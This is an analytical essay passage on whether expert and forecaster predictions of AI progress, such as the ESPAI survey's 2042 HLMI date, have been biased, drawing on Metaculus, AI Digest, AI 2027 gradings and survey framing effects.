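LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same people more than once. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases are consistent with expecting faster progress. But this is a single revision, and the question was about AI's impact rather than when it would arrive. Also, while 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a level, 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

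Metaculus, a forecasting website, is the clearest exception. In 2020 its users' median forecast put general AI 50 years away, and by early 2025 the median date was about 2031. Over the following year it moved later, to 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. A year without general AI would justify a small move later, but the date moved by two years, so the expected wait grew. Metaculus defines general AI differently from ESPAI, with four conditions that include robotics, and its forecasters choose to take part. Still, the reversal shows that a forecast that has been moving earlier can start moving later.

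### Forecasters who had caught up

If the error came from one surprise, people who learned from it should have forecast better afterwards. Steinhardt did forecast better when he made his own predictions for the following year after the 2022 result. The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th, slightly above. These percentiles average 53.5, close to the 50 expected from an unbiased forecaster, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the follow-up contest as another case of forecasters underestimating progress.

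A larger group forecast 2025 fairly well, underestimating progress slightly overall but by much less than the tournament's forecasters did. At about the time of the latest ESPAI round, 421 people forecast 2025 scores on five benchmarks in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and for RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual). It was too low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high for fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

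Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, so they can't represent the conference authors. But their forecasts show that by the end of 2024 it was possible to predict benchmarks without a large bias. The disagreement over the 2042 date is partly about whether the ESPAI respondents had also stopped underestimating progress. They had already moved their HLMI date 18 years earlier since 2022, so a correction factor measured on people who answered before ChatGPT would shorten their horizon a second time for the same surprise. The LEAP results suggest that some specialists still underestimated progress in late 2025, though this evidence rests mainly on 15 programming problems and one METR measurement.

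### Tests, and one fast period

The evidence for pessimism also contains fewer independent observations than it seems to. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the tournament, the Olympiad also tests mathematics, and most of the remaining questions are about code. A breakthrough in training models to reason step by step would raise nearly all these scores together.

The Olympiad result depended on the year's problems as well. Models from OpenAI and Google solved the same five of six, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A different set might have delayed the medal by a year. The domain experts' forecast would still have been clearly pessimistic, but their factor would rise from 0.38 to 0.5, and using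 it to correct ESPAI would move 2042 to 2033 instead of 2031.

Benchmark scores are also easier to raise than the ability to do a job. Some forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected fast progress on software benchmarks because laboratories train their models to do well on them. HLMI also covers tasks that nobody has turned into a test, so its date depends on the slowest tasks. In the 2016 record, the slowest were physical tasks, on which respondents tended to expect too much progress.

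Forecasters were also too pessimistic about measures other than test scores. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from the right starting point, the growth of two to three times a year that many of them assumed would have given at most about $19 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, the tournament's superforecasters had also made forecasts about the growth of computing power used in training that had already proved wrong. But revenue and computing power are inputs to AI progress or signs of demand for it, and there is no known way to convert either into the number of years left until HLMI.

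The 2016 milestone forecasts are a counterexample to the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". The clear run of pessimism starts with forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 and covers about five years. Progress was fast throughout, which would make even unbiased forecasters look pessimistic. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

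## Whether there is one bias or several

Multiplying the 2042 horizon by one factor makes sense only if AI forecasts share a single bias. The forecasts scored since 2019 suggest they don't, because the same people could be too early on one question and too late on another.

### Where the true values fell

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, which ran the questions as a tournament with prize money. The forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used them to test the forecasts for bias.

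For each question, Metaculus combined its users' forecasts into a probability distribution, and Prieto looked at where the true value fell in it. If *F* is the cumulative distribution and *x* the true value, the position is *u* = *F*(*x*), the probability that forecasters gave to a value no higher than *x*. Suppose they gave a 90% chance to a benchmark score of 70% or less, and the best system scored 70%. Then the position is 0.9, and progress was faster than they expected. On some questions a lower number meant faster progress, so Prieto reversed the positions for those.

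As with the probabilities from the 2022 tournament, an unbiased forecaster's positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. They bunch towards 1 if she is pessimistic, towards 0 if she is optimistic, and at both ends if she is overconfident. Prieto compared the 69 positions with an even spread using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of positions below any point. He found no evidence of bias. But with 69 questions, the test rejects an even spread only if that gap exceeds about 16 percentage points, so about 65% of the true values could have landed above the forecast median without the test detecting a bias.

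The picture changed when Prieto sorted the questions by subject:

| Subject | Example | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Expected too little |
| Compute | Chip performance per dollar | Expected too much |
| Publications | New papers in a subfield | Expected too much |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

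In a regression, benchmarks differed from each of the other three subjects at the 1% level. The difference from economic indicators is less certain, because the two confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

Opposite biases on different subjects can easily cancel out when the questions are pooled. Suppose half the questions are about benchmarks, with true values spread evenly over the upper half of the forecast distributions, and half are about compute, with true values spread evenly over the lower half. Together the positions cover 0 to 1 evenly, so the test detects no bias even though the forecasters were biased on both subjects. With two benchmark questions for each compute question, the same forecasters would look pessimistic. The pooled result therefore depends partly on which subjects the question writers chose and how many questions they wrote about each.

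Only the benchmark questions are directly about what AI can do. Prieto doubted that some of the others measured AI progress. The compute questions included the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, many of which run numerical simulations. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. In a reply to a Metaculus employee, Prieto attributed the biggest compute misses to a temporary spike in chip prices, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. If he is right, the compute forecasts proved too optimistic largely because of one unlucky event, and a correction based on that error would be useless now.

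Other Metaculus records show no clear bias in either direction. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, found 16 numeric questions with obvious implications for the speed of progress, and these split evenly, eight in each direction. Prieto also checked 34 questions from an earlier series, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, and again found no bias, though there were too few questions to analyze by subject.

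### Forecasts for a single year

The AI Digest survey can be used to compare the same people's errors on different subjects over the same period. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nine in ten expected HLMI by 2040, so if short timelines reflect a general habit of expecting too much too soon, that habit should have shown up in this survey.

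Epoch AI published the medians and the outcomes. The last column below divides the actual gain over the year by the forecast gain, so a figure above 1 means that respondents were pessimistic:

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
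| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |

Correcting the survey's outdated starting figure for revenue lowers that ratio to about 1.6, which is still a large miss for a forecast one year ahead. Respondents could also give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 58% of these ranges contained the actual revenue, while 87% contained the SWE-bench score.

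If scores rise evenly through the year, inverting the ratios gives correction factors. The factor from Cybench is 0.57, which would move a forecast of 2042 to 2034, and the factor from SWE-bench is 1.27, which would move it to 2047. The corrections go in opposite directions even though both tests involve working with code and the same people forecast both at the same time.

The respondents' explanations suggest that the two errors had little to do with a general feeling about AI. On Cybench, many misjudged how laboratories would behave, expecting them to avoid reporting high scores because evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench, some reasonably argued that scores rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. But all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve more problems than all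 of those models had together.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two opposite errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among similar people who answered in the weeks afterwards.

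One participant's record shows the same instability over a longer period. Ajeya Cotra, the forecasting researcher behind the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in the survey. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast ($17 billion) was far too low. In January 2026 she made new predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year. By mid-August she judged in Planned Obsolescence that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while video and event organising were roughly on track. A correction based on her 2025 benchmark forecasts would have moved her 2026 dates later and made them less accurate. However, the 2026 tasks were different, and she had picked ones that were easy to specify, which she thought also made them easier for AI.

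### The pace of AI 2027

A group with even shorter timelines erred more clearly towards optimism. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, far surpassing human ability, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

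This ratio compares speeds, so its inverse works like a correction factor. At 65% of the predicted pace, everything takes 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as long, and the events set in 2027 run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averages over subjects range from 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so counting each prediction equally raises the result. The AI Futures Project preferred the average over subjects because it considered compute less informative than direct measures of capability. The correction factor is 1.7 at 58% and 1.2 at 84%.

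The errors went in both directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario had SWE-bench scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the group's staff had also entered the AI Digest survey, and each did worst on SWE-bench or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

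The lowest grade, 17%, went to "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up an AI company's own software research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said that most of this miss came from overestimating uplift in early 2025. As a result, the group's estimate at the end of the year had only reached about the level where the scenario began.

An invented example shows how such a grade can arise. A forecaster thinks AI speeds up research by 20% today and will speed it up by 50% in a year, a rise of 30 points. The true figures turn out to be 0% and 25%. Measured from her mistaken starting point, the speed-up rose by five points, or 17% of the predicted pace, but measured from the true starting point, it rose by 25 points, or 83%. Her main error was overestimating the current level, so the natural correction is to add a fixed delay to her forecast. Multiplying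 her remaining horizon by six, as the 17% figure would imply, would badly overcorrect.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a second grading, which puts the pace at 70–90% and uses 75% as a single figure, lowering the correction factor from 1.54 to 1.33. Some of that improvement may not come from faster progress, because the graders dropped the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the scenario had done badly. Their largest remaining error was about public concern over AI, which they had expected to grow much more. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern, forecasting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

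Applying the factor of 1.33 to the latest ESPAI round would move 2042 to 2048. There is little reason to do this, since the factor describes people who predicted superintelligence within three years. The AI Futures Project expected too much progress on software tasks, while the specialists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to have expected too little.

### Why a hit rate has no direction

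Many forecasting records consist only of hits and misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

Neither percentage shows whether the predictions were optimistic or pessimistic. Suppose two people make predictions about the same ten events. One predicts that all ten will happen within a year, and the other predicts that none will. If five do, both people have a hit rate of 50%, but the first person's errors are all optimistic and the second person's are all pessimistic.

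The actual misses include both kinds. The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would tail off, but its scorecard shows that investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The report also predicted that Apple's research would speed up the spread of personal AI that runs on the user's own device, but this didn't happen.

The authors say that their misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The format of the predictions almost guarantees that misses will look like optimism about timing. A prediction that something will happen within 12 months can fail only if the event comes later or never, while an event that comes far sooner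 than the authors expected counts as an ordinary hit.

A hit rate also can't show overconfidence unless the forecasters stated probabilities. They got 33 hits. If they thought each prediction had an even chance, they should have expected 34 or 35, and if they thought each was 80% likely, they should have expected 55. They gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from the record whether they were overconfident.

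### Separate corrections or none

One response to these mixed results is to correct each group of forecasters and each type of question separately. The differences between subjects in the Metaculus tournament are too large to be due to chance, and a single correction factor would make some forecasts worse. Correcting each part of a forecast can also reveal an error that correcting only the final date would hide. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an older model by Cotra, which used the computing power needed to train strong AI to estimate when it would arrive. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but her estimate of algorithmic improvement was 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements.

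Correcting mental and physical tasks separately can delay HLMI even when the average correction would leave its date unchanged, because HLMI requires machines to do every task. Suppose respondents expect the last mental task and the last physical task both to fall in 2042, and that their past factors are 0.5 for mental tasks and 1.5 for physical ones. The corrected dates are 2033 and 2051, so HLMI can't arrive before 2051, whereas applying the average factor of 1 would leave the date at 2042. Even strong evidence that respondents are too pessimistic about mathematics and code would then not bring HLMI closer.

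Separate corrections would each have to be estimated from very little data. Four equal groups of Metaculus questions would have about 17 each, and with 17 questions an unbiased forecaster's average position can easily fall anywhere between 0.36 and 0.64. Dividing them again by type of forecaster would leave only a handful in each group. It is also hard to know how finely to divide the questions. The AI Futures Project was too optimistic about company valuations and slightly too pessimistic about revenue, though both are economic indicators.

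The other response is to treat the mixed signs as evidence that the average error is near zero, and leave 2042 unchanged. HLMI doesn't belong to any of the categories that people have scored, so nobody knows which correction it should get. If factors of 0.5 and 2 seem equally likely, there is no reason to prefer an earlier date to a later one, but there is a reason to widen the range, since one factor gives 2033 and the other 2060. The weakness of this argument is that the average depends on the mix of questions, as it did at Metaculus, so a different tournament could have produced a different average from the same forecasters.

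Statisticians usually compromise by giving a group's own average error a weight of *w* and the overall average a weight of 1 − *w*, where

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

Here *τ* is how much the true biases differ between groups, *σ* is the scatter of individual errors and *n* is the number of forecasts in the group. All groups get the same correction if *τ* is zero, and each gets its own if *τ* is large. On the scale from 0 to 1 that Prieto used, *σ* is about 0.29. For a group of 17 questions, *w* is about two-thirds if the true biases typically differ by 0.1, but only about 15% if they differ by 0.03. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of *τ*.

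### Evidence that could decide it

Differences in bias are easier to establish between forecasters than between questions, because we don't have to wait for the outcome. If two groups answer the same question, the gap between their errors equals the gap between their forecasts, whatever happens. The AGI researchers and other AI researchers gave median dates 18 years apart, so they can't both be unbiased. By contrast, a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel describes the differences among economists, computer scientists, people from industry and policy experts as statistically small. The same correction could work for all four groups, if they need one.

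The only way to tell a real bias on one type of question from an accident is to check whether the error has the same sign on new questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to 2023, but he thought that forecasters had already partly learned from this. Metaculus then opened a question about the average position of the true values on later benchmark questions. An average near 0.5 would favour dropping the separate correction for benchmarks, and one well above 0.5 would favour keeping it.

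The benchmark error appears to have shrunk so far. Forecasters underestimated benchmark results in the Metaculus tournament and the 2022 tournament, but not consistently in the 2025 survey. They have overestimated public concern twice, though the groups were similar and the periods largely overlapped.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue its panel until 2028, by which time enough questions should have resolved to compare the same panelists' errors across subjects. For the ESPAI itself, the best test is the 2016 task list. By early 2023, its respondents had been too pessimistic about text and code and too optimistic about games and robots. If forecasts for the tasks that have come due since then show the same split, that would support correcting mental and physical tasks separately. If the errors have changed sign or vanished, the split was probably due to which technologies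 happened to advance first.

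## How much the wording of a question moves the answer

AI Impacts asks in several ways when machines will match human workers, and the answers differ by more than most corrections anyone could draw from past forecasts. Even people who agreed on a correction factor would still have to agree on which date to apply it to.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

In each ESPAI, AI Impacts asks a random half of the sample to name years and the other half to give probabilities, so the two halves should hold much the same beliefs. Any large difference between their answers is a framing effect, caused by the question's wording rather than its content.

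In 2016, AI Impacts asked half of its survey respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was in 40 years. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. AI Impacts had meant to ask this second group about 50 years, so the question matches the first group's median answer only because of a typing error. The second group also gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years. If their probability kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 50% after 60 years instead of 40.

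The effect was larger in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of that round for AI Impacts, lists the raw medians. Respondents who named years gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within 20. Those who gave probabilities reached the same levels at 10 and 40 years, twice as long. The averaged curves show the same ratio, with Grace and colleagues reporting 17 years for one format and 34 for the other.

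The effect appears in more than one survey and among people who aren't AI researchers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed conference authors in 2019 and found that timelines were 57% shorter when respondents named years than when they gave probabilities. AI Impacts had also seen the effect when testing its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

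Whenever HLMI arrives, the correction factor for the 2023 respondents who named years will be twice the factor for those who gave probabilities, so at most one of the two groups can be unbiased. If the formats differed by the same ratio in the latest round, its 18-year horizon combines horizons of roughly 13 and 26 years, which would put HLMI in 2037 and 2050. Those dates are 13 years apart, while a correction factor of 1.5 would move the combined forecast of 2042 by only nine years.

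It is unclear which format is more accurate. The answers may differ partly because people who must name a year for a 90% chance of HLMI have no good way to say that it may never come, whereas people who give probabilities can keep all three low.

### Ten tasks, and then twenty-four

AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts when they state probabilities than when they name years. Levermore, who scored the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks, disagreed. He compared the two formats at ten years for ten of the tasks and found that stating probabilities gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two. One of the five, transcribing speech, seems to be in the wrong group. Respondents who named years gave it a 50% chance within ten years and those who stated probabilities gave it 65%, so stating probabilities made that forecast earlier. The corrected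 count is four later, three the same and three earlier.

The medians that AI Impacts published allow the same comparison for 24 of the 32 tasks. In the table below, a lower chance means a later forecast:

| Chance within ten years, from those who named years | Tasks | Others gave a lower chance | Same chance | Higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
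| All | 24 | 15 | 5 | 4 |

Levermore was right that the effect isn't consistent, but his sample happened to include none of the six tasks in the first row, where the effect is strongest. For those tasks, which include folding laundry and beating the best StarCraft players, the other half of the respondents gave chances of only 40% to 70%. Some of that drop is probably noise, because each median comes from about 20 people, and tasks with an extreme answer in one format will tend to look less extreme in the other.

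For the 15 tasks in the second row, the formats nearly agree at even odds: respondents who gave probabilities averaged 42% instead of 50%. One fixed distortion can't explain both that small gap on narrow tasks and a doubling of the horizon on HLMI, so no single conversion can translate answers from one format to the other.

### Every task and every occupation

The largest difference is between HLMI, which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Respondents have put it decades later in every round:

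| Round | HLMI | Full automation | Gap | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Together, the latest dates would mean that for 56 years machines could do every task better than people but still could not do at least one job. The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but only because both horizons have shrunk. The ratio of the longer horizon to the shorter has grown in every round. It is now 4.1, slightly larger than the factor of 4 from the 1957 chess prediction, so switching from one question to the other moves the date about as much as correcting for one of the founders' worst predictions.

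*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers the explanation that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which would take longer. But AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both definitions. The explanation can still be partly right if respondents also misread the question as being about adoption.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so anyone who fears one should give a later date for full automation. Suppose HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year, with even odds within the 24 years that respondents gave in 2023. For this fear alone to push the 50% date for full automation out to 93 years, respondents would have to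 see almost a 3% chance every year of a catastrophe that ends AI research for good. That amounts to about even odds of such a catastrophe within 24 years, which seems far too pessimistic for this fear to explain most of the gap.

The other difference is what respondents do just before they answer. Those who get the full-automation question have already forecast when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They have also named an existing job that they think will be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that will happen. In 2016 the median forecast for this last job was 100 years, and the median for full automation was 90. Respondents seem to have largely carried their answer over from one question to the next.

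The later date may be the less distorted one. Full automation can't happen until the hardest job is automated, and a respondent who has just pictured that job may give a more considered answer than one who reads "every task" and thinks of typical tasks. The 2016 respondents put the automation of AI researchers alone at 50 years, ten years after HLMI, even though HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does.

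A third approach gives a date close to the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked people what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human level 19 years after the 2023 survey, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But HLMI requires the slowest area to reach human level too, and the median is weak evidence of when that would happen.

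Four survey rounds have measured the gap but not explained it, partly because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from round to round so that it can report changes in opinion. To find out which difference matters, it would have to vary one at a time, for example by asking about HLMI after the questions on jobs.

Changes to the definition that should alter the answer have had less predictable effects. AI Impacts tightened the definition of HLMI in 2016, partly because it feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. The median answer in the comparable format was 2057, later than the 2040–2050 that *Future progress in artificial intelligence* had reported. Zhang and colleagues loosened the definition in 2019, asking when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their new respondents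 said 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang's method gives for the 2016 survey.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey again, using the same strict definition. The group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though a sample this small could shift that much by chance. The looser wording brought the date 16 years closer when compared with this group's new forecast, but made no difference when compared with the full 2016 sample.

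### Turning the answers into a headline

Adamczewski examined how much the 2023 dates depend on the analysis. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. They choose the curve that minimizes squared errors in probability, which treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% like a miss of five points near 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed, even though some of the individual fits had been very poor.

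The choice between mean and median when combining respondents' curves matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by some year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 100%. The mean is 33% and the median is 5%. For early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. For late years, a few firm doubters pull the mean below the median. A curve of medians therefore starts lower, rises more steeply and finishes higher than a curve of means, giving a narrower range of dates.

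Neither the mean nor the median of the probabilities describes the group well when opinion is split. Adamczewski found that the answers on full automation for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and 100%. Averaging the years instead doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Adamczewski chose the median of the probabilities because it gives the same result as the median of the years, but he had "very low" confidence that it was better than the mean. The choice may not matter much for the 50% date of HLMI. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which also uses medians, moved the date from the 2016 survey by only three years.

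Adamczewski's most consequential change was to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question. He pooled the answers with equal weight:

| 2023 forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. He recommends dropping the single headline year and saying that experts give automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range doesn't show how widely the respondents disagreed. The middle half of their answers for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%.

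He pooled the questions because readers rarely see both dates. He checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey, and seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The way survey results are presented encourages this. For example, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* leads with a date of 2059 for HLMI and mentions in brackets that this figure leaves out the later answers on full automation.

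One objection is that pooling mixes a good measure with a bad one if respondents misunderstood one of the questions. The two questions also need not be weighted equally, since more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Adamczewski replies that the published HLMI date already pools two formats with very different answers, so anyone who refuses to pool across wordings should also report the two formats separately. This is a fair point about consistency, but it equally supports reporting four dates, one for each question and format.

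His analysis moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, slightly more than doubling the horizon. Someone who accepted 2073 but thought researchers were pessimistic enough that the horizon should be halved would correct the date to 2048, one year after the uncorrected HLMI date.

### A question about other people's votes

In 2025 people disputed a Forecasting Research Institute survey question that didn't ask respondents for their own probabilities. The question gave the institute's expert panel, LEAP, three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

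*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged this account of the results. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. The closest of three scenarios may still be a poor match, so even the probability that a scenario will be the closest match is not the probability that it will happen. A predicted share of votes also differs from a probability. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers 30%, and so does someone who thinks a 30% share is only slightly more likely than not.

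The size of the difference depends on how much a panelist expects her colleagues to disagree. Let *p* be her own probability that the rapid scenario will be the closest match. She expects a share *a* of the panel to choose it if it is and a share *b* to choose it if it isn't. Her expected share is then

*s* = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*.

This equals *p* if she expects everyone to judge correctly, with *a* = 100% and *b* = 0. If she expects *a* = 80% and *b* = 10%, an answer of 23% means *p* is about 19%. If *b* is 20% instead, the same answer means *p* is 5%.

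The institute changed the sentence in both its report and its own post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. One of the panel's forecasters had also described the question wrongly in the discussion, and took the mistake as evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. Oddly, members of the public gave the rapid scenario 26%, more than the experts did, even though they expected less progress than experts on 71% of the comparable forecasts.

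Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on another study, in which 69 economists gave a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 an average probability of 14%, compared with the panel's 23%. The economists may be more sceptical than the panel, or the two groups may have answered different questions, which makes such results hard to compare.

### Matching a correction to its question

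Some findings hold up under either wording. The HLMI horizon shortened so much between 2022 and 2023 that even the question format that gives later dates produced a figure of 34 years in 2023, below the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. The evidence that researchers moved their dates earlier is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

The size and even the direction of the respondents' error are less certain. If 16 of the narrow tasks in the 2016 survey prove feasible within ten years, the respondents who named years were too optimistic, since they expected 18 or 19, and those who gave probabilities were too pessimistic, since they expected about 13. A correction that moved both groups' dates in the same direction would make one group's forecasts less accurate.

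Levermore scored only the respondents who named years, so his finding of almost no bias is evidence about that question format. The 2042 date combines answers from both formats. If people who name years are also unbiased about HLMI, the date that needs no correction is the one from their half of the sample, around 2037. Using it would move the published date five years earlier.

That step assumes that people answer questions about narrow tasks the way they answer the HLMI question. In its notes on the 2016 survey, AI Impacts said it was unclear whether the narrow-task answers were more like those about HLMI or those about occupations. A correction factor from the narrow tasks might therefore apply to 2042, to 2098 or to neither. The occupation forecasts can also be checked against what happened, starting with the one for truck drivers. In 2016 both halves of the sample gave even odds that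 machines could do that job within ten years, a period that ended in 2026.

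## Whether a short-range record says anything about long-range forecasts

Almost every AI forecast scored since 2016 concerns a single task or measurement a few years ahead. The latest ESPAI forecast for HLMI is for 18 years ahead and covers every task. Even if someone had measured the respondents' errors on narrow tasks perfectly and found a correction factor of 0.5, moving the HLMI date from 2042 to 2033 would still require assuming that they make the same error about HLMI.

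### From single tasks to every task

One argument for that assumption is that AI Impacts puts its questions about milestones and about HLMI to the same pool of conference authors, so a correction drawn from milestones is at least based on the right group. These authors presumably also bring the same habits of judgement to both questions. A researcher who doesn't notice how fast other groups are moving will miss it whether she is forecasting when AI will write essays or when it will do all human work. Finally, HLMI consists of narrow tasks and arrives when AI can do the last of them, so if each task arrives in half the time she expects, HLMI does too.

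The arithmetic of that last step is sound. HLMI can't arrive until machines can do the slowest task, so if every task's horizon needs the same correction factor, the HLMI horizon needs it too. The argument fails if the slowest tasks need a different factor from the tasks in the record, or if respondents make mistakes when combining the tasks into one forecast.

Combining forecasts for individual tasks incorrectly can cause a large error. Suppose HLMI required only ten tasks, and machines had an even chance of mastering each one within 18 years, with the same chance every year. If the tasks were independent, the chance of mastering all ten within 18 years would be 1 in 1,024, and it would take about 70 years to reach 50%. A respondent who answered "18 years" for the whole set, because a typical task takes that long, would be too optimistic by a factor of nearly four. But if all ten tasks depended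 on a single breakthrough, machines would master them at the same time, and 18 years would be right.

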